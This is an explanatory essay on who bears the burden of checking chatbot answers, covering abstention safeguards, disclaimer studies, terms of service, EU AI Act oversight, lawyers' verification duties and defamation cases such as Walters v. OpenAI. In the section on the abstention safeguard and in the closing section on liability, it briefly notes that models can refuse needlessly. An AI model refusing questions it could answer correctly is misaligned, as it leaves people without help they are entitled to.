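If a model declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong, users don't have to recognise the error, because they never receive it. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard of this kind, which made a model decline when its two answers to a question disagreed. Their results also show that the safeguard has a drawback for users.

| Model | Questions left unanswered | Wrong share of the answers given | Wrong answers avoided per right answer lost |
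|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% → 30% | 28% → 13% | About 2 |
| GPT-5 | 7% → 44% | 47% → 25% | About 4 |
| Grok 4 | 4% → 49% | 49% → 29% | About 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% → 46% | 45% → 37% | About 3 |

*Calculated from the rounded results of Kalai and colleagues, without → with the safeguard.*

With the safeguard, GPT-5 left nearly half of the questions unanswered, but it avoided about four wrong answers for every right answer it lost. If an unanswered question does neither good nor harm, the safeguard is worthwhile when a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. For Gemini 3 Pro, the threshold is about half. Most medical questions should exceed both thresholds, though a pub quiz with no penalty for guessing would not.

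These gaps would presumably be smaller on everyday questions, which models get wrong less often. A model can also refuse too much, and someone who doesn't know the subject can't tell a needless refusal from a sensible one. Or it can decline most of the questions it should and still get many of the others wrong, as Qwen3.5-9B does in *Know2Guess*.

A model is also most likely to refuse the kind of question she wanted help with. A refusal is more useful if it refers her to another source, such as a pharmacist or a named document she can understand. Otherwise, she may ask another chatbot that will answer.

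The safeguard misses some errors because a model can give the same wrong answer twice. Other models may share these errors. If a user checks one of them with a second chatbot, it may well agree, and she will become more confident in the wrong answer.

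## Warnings and rules that leave the checking to the user

The terms of the big chatbots leave users to catch any errors that get past these aids. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to "evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case" before using or sharing it. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) tell users not to rely on an answer "without independently confirming" its accuracy, and warn that detail can make a wrong answer look accurate. In its terms for the chatbot Copilot, Microsoft (2025) asks users to "check the information you get from Copilot before you make decisions or act". The same terms describe Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", but Microsoft has since said this wording needs updating, according to ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'*.

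The woman with the Spanish letter can't follow any of these instructions without a bilingual reader, and if she had one, she might not have needed the chatbot.

The terms also limit what users can recover if they miss an error. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their services at the user's own risk. OpenAI caps its liability at $100 or the user's payments over the last 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's cap is the same, except that it counts only the last six months. Where the law allows such limits, someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic.

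Most users probably never read these terms. What they see is a line near the chat box, such as "AI can make mistakes".

### Doubting everything or judging better

A warning may only make people warier of every answer, or it may help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and without a warning she rejects 5 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones. With a warning that only makes her warier, she might reject 10 wrong answers and 28 right ones, whereas with one that helps her tell right from wrong, she might reject 10 wrong answers and still only 8 right ones.

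Her detection rate doubles from 25% to 50% in both cases. But with general doubt she loses four more right answers for every extra error she catches, and she would do nearly as well by throwing away 25 more answers at random. General doubt therefore helps her little more than using the chatbot less would. Using it less may be sensible for medical questions, but it doesn't involve checking the answers.

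An older experiment, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), found that a warning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The 419 participants each saw 18 answers from GPT-3.5, a third of them right, a third subtly wrong and a third obviously wrong. In one example, the subtle version changed "white" to a "pale violet hue" and the obvious version changed it to neon green. With every answer, about half of the participants also saw a notice that the answer might contain inaccurate information. The notice was modelled on the one ChatGPT used at the time.

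| Answer | Average accuracy rating, without → with warning | Share recognised as wrong, without → with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3.98 → 4.00 | Not applicable |
| Subtly wrong | 3.29 → 3.13 | 25% → 32% |
| Obviously wrong | 2.56 → 2.30 | 48% → 57% |

*Results from Nahar and colleagues. Ratings run from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).*

The warning lowered participants' ratings of wrong answers but barely changed their ratings of right ones, so it did more than make them doubt answers in general. Warned participants still missed about two thirds of the subtle errors. The warning cut the number of missed subtle errors by 9% and the number of missed obvious errors by 17%, so it helped most with the errors that people were already better at catching. It had no clear effect on how often participants chose to share wrong answers.

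Participants also had to rate the accuracy of every answer, which ordinary users don't do, so the warning may have less effect in practice. Nahar and colleagues suggest that the warning may have worked because their participants were relatively good at telling true from false, since extra motivation doesn't help people who lack the necessary knowledge. They didn't ask what participants already knew, so they couldn't test this.

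The evidence on medical disclaimers is weaker. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, to judge 15 chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. On average, 58% of participants disagreed that a wrong reply was accurate, and 23% agreed. For the seven replies with a disclaimer, between 50% and 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion, depending on the reply. The range for the other replies was 41% to 89%, although the 41% doesn't fit the other percentages in the paper and may be a mistake.

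The content of the replies seems to explain much of this variation. Among the replies with a disclaimer, people were most likely to want a second opinion on one that wrongly told the user to ignore heartburn because it is never dangerous, and least likely to want one on an accurate reply about a rash. The heartburn reply was the only wrong reply with a disclaimer, so the study can't show whether disclaimers help people recognise wrong advice. Denecke and Gabarron call their results exploratory. They labelled the replies as accurate or inaccurate themselves, without a clinician, and showed them to everyone in the same order.

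In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied 500 adults in the United States to see whether a longer warning would work better than the usual short notice. One group saw only the short notice, under five scripted conversations about health. The other groups first read a series of cards, each describing a risk, giving an example of a bad answer and explaining what was wrong with it. Some cards dealt specifically with health, and some groups also read about how language models produce errors.

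The cards lowered average trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and the health-specific cards lowered it further. The cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot. That confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

Among people who saw only the short notice, those who did worst on a two-question test about AI trusted chatbots most and felt surest about when to rely on them. The cards brought these low scorers closer to the others. Their loss of some confidence may be an improvement, because they had the least reason to be confident.

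Participants' comments suggest why the cards did not help them decide. Many wrote that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. One said that some of the example answers had seemed fine "before it was pointed out what was wrong with them". The card had supplied the knowledge this person lacked, but a card can't do that for an answer the chatbot hasn't written yet. Zhou, Tu and colleagues did not measure whether anyone became better at recognising wrong answers. Every group saw some kind of warning, so the experiment also did not test whether the short notice works better than no warning.

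### Trained overseers in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes people chosen by an organisation responsible for checking. Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

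The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of what it calls *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, two such people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

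Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. The nurses and physicians described earlier trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object that official frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can.

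High-risk systems include those used for hiring, grading exams, deciding who gets credit, and some police and court work, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

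Ordinary chatbot questions mostly fall outside these rules. A general chatbot isn't a high-risk system just because someone asks it about a headache, and the Act's duties for organisations that use AI don't apply to a person who uses it privately. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, but that doesn't help anyone judge the answer. So nobody has to oversee a chatbot's advice on whether to accept a loan, even though the law requires a trained overseer when a bank uses AI to assess the application.

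### A duty to verify for lawyers

Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they submit to a court, whether or not they used AI to prepare it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises that relying on an AI tool's output without appropriate verification could breach a lawyer's duty of competence. How much verification is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. Before filing anything in court, lawyers must review the output for errors, including citations of cases that don't exist.

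The opinion doesn't require a lawyer to check everything. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts may not have to read them all if she has compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. This comparison checks the tool's error rate rather than each answer.

A small test can't rule out a high error rate, though. If a lawyer finds no errors in 20 summaries, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). She would need about 300 error-free summaries to lower that limit to 1%. If errors are concentrated in summaries of unusual contracts, a test on standard ones would mislead her however many she read.

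Some courts have added more specific rules. A practice note from the Supreme Court of New South Wales, which took effect in February 2025, requires authors who used generative AI for written submissions to verify that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. They can't rely solely on another generative AI tool to do this, which is a sensible precaution because models often share errors. California's Rule 10.430, adopted in 2025, requires courts that allow generative AI to have a policy that judges and staff must take reasonable steps to verify the material it produces.

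Duties like these suit lawyers, who can usually check a citation quickly, but they are harder on people who represent themselves. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, these people also certify, by signing a filing, that its legal arguments have a proper basis to the best of their knowledge after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances". For someone without legal training, a reasonable inquiry might include searching for a case by name, but she often asked the chatbot in order to find out whether the case supports her argument.

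### The journalist who had the document

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, used ChatGPT to summarise a complaint that the Second Amendment Foundation had filed against the attorney general of Washington state. ChatGPT gave good summaries of the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the complaint instead, it first replied that it couldn't open links, then invented a complaint accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from the foundation. Riehl had a copy of the real complaint and found within two hours that the accusation was false. He never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

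In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about errors, ChatGPT had indicated that it couldn't open the link, and Riehl had the document. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, partly because of the warnings and OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors. Walters could not recover damages either, because Riehl had not believed the accusation and Walters admitted that he had lost nothing.

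Much of this reasoning depends on Riehl's ability to check. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025, alleging that Google's AI search summaries falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. Unlike Riehl, those customers had no complaint to compare with the summary, because the attorney general had not sued. To be sure of that, they would have had to know which court records to search, which is harder than comparing a summary with a document.

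If the allegations are true, readers believed the false statement and the company lost money, so Google would lack two of the facts that helped OpenAI. Google could still argue that it took reasonable care and that its warnings should have made readers doubt the summary. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that a general disclaimer shouldn't protect a company from liability, since a newspaper could not escape it by printing a notice that its stories might be wrong. The Georgia court gave the disclaimers more weight, but a trial court's decision doesn't bind courts in other states.

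Later cases have not resolved the question. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot, but they settled in August 2025 without a ruling on warnings. The following month, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI because its chatbot Grok had falsely stated on the social network X that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. An interim order under German law is weak evidence of how an American court would treat the same warning.

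Defamation law also protects the person a statement is about, not the user who relies on it. The nearest precedent for a misled user is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. This was wrong, and he lost money by relying on it. The chatbot had linked to another page of the airline's website that gave the correct policy. The tribunal still ruled for Moffatt, because the airline could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

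Moffatt won even though he could have found the error with one click, more easily than Riehl found his. One difference is that Air Canada was answering questions about its own policy and had the means to get the answer right. OpenAI can't be expected to know every fact a user might ask about, so the decision may not help someone who gets a wrong answer from a general chatbot.

### Who is in a better position to check

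Providers have good reasons to leave some checks to users. A provider doesn't know whether someone asking about a drug dose is writing a novel or treating a child, so it can't tell how much checking the answer needs. It also can't have people review every answer. Chatterji and colleagues counted about 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in mid-2025, and at a minute per message, reading them would take 7.5 million people working 40 hours a week. If providers were liable for every error, they might also refuse many questions that their models usually get right.

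Mitchell and colleagues make the opposite case, mainly about agents. They argue that users bear almost all the responsibility for oversight but have virtually none of the tools they need for it. An agent's user may have to approve one step after another, and people who approve many requests stop paying attention to them. The researchers also repeat Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when she has to step in. A chatbot user who stops writing her own code may likewise become worse at spotting bad code.

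The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. If a model writes the wrong date in an email about a user's own meeting, that person is clearly the user. To catch an error about a rare drug interaction, the user might need a pharmacist, while the provider can test its model on thousands of such questions and make it decline those it tends to get wrong. The provider can't check the particular answer either, but it can reduce how many wrong answers users receive.

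A rule that treats a short notice as enough gives the provider less reason to have its model decline to answer. A provider whose model declines gives up some right answers and may lose customers, while a notice costs almost nothing. The Georgia court also considered OpenAI's work on reducing errors, so its decision doesn't mean that a warning alone is enough. A court could also ask whether the warning gave the user a practical way to find the error. Riehl had one in his files, but the customers Wolf River describes may not have known where to look.
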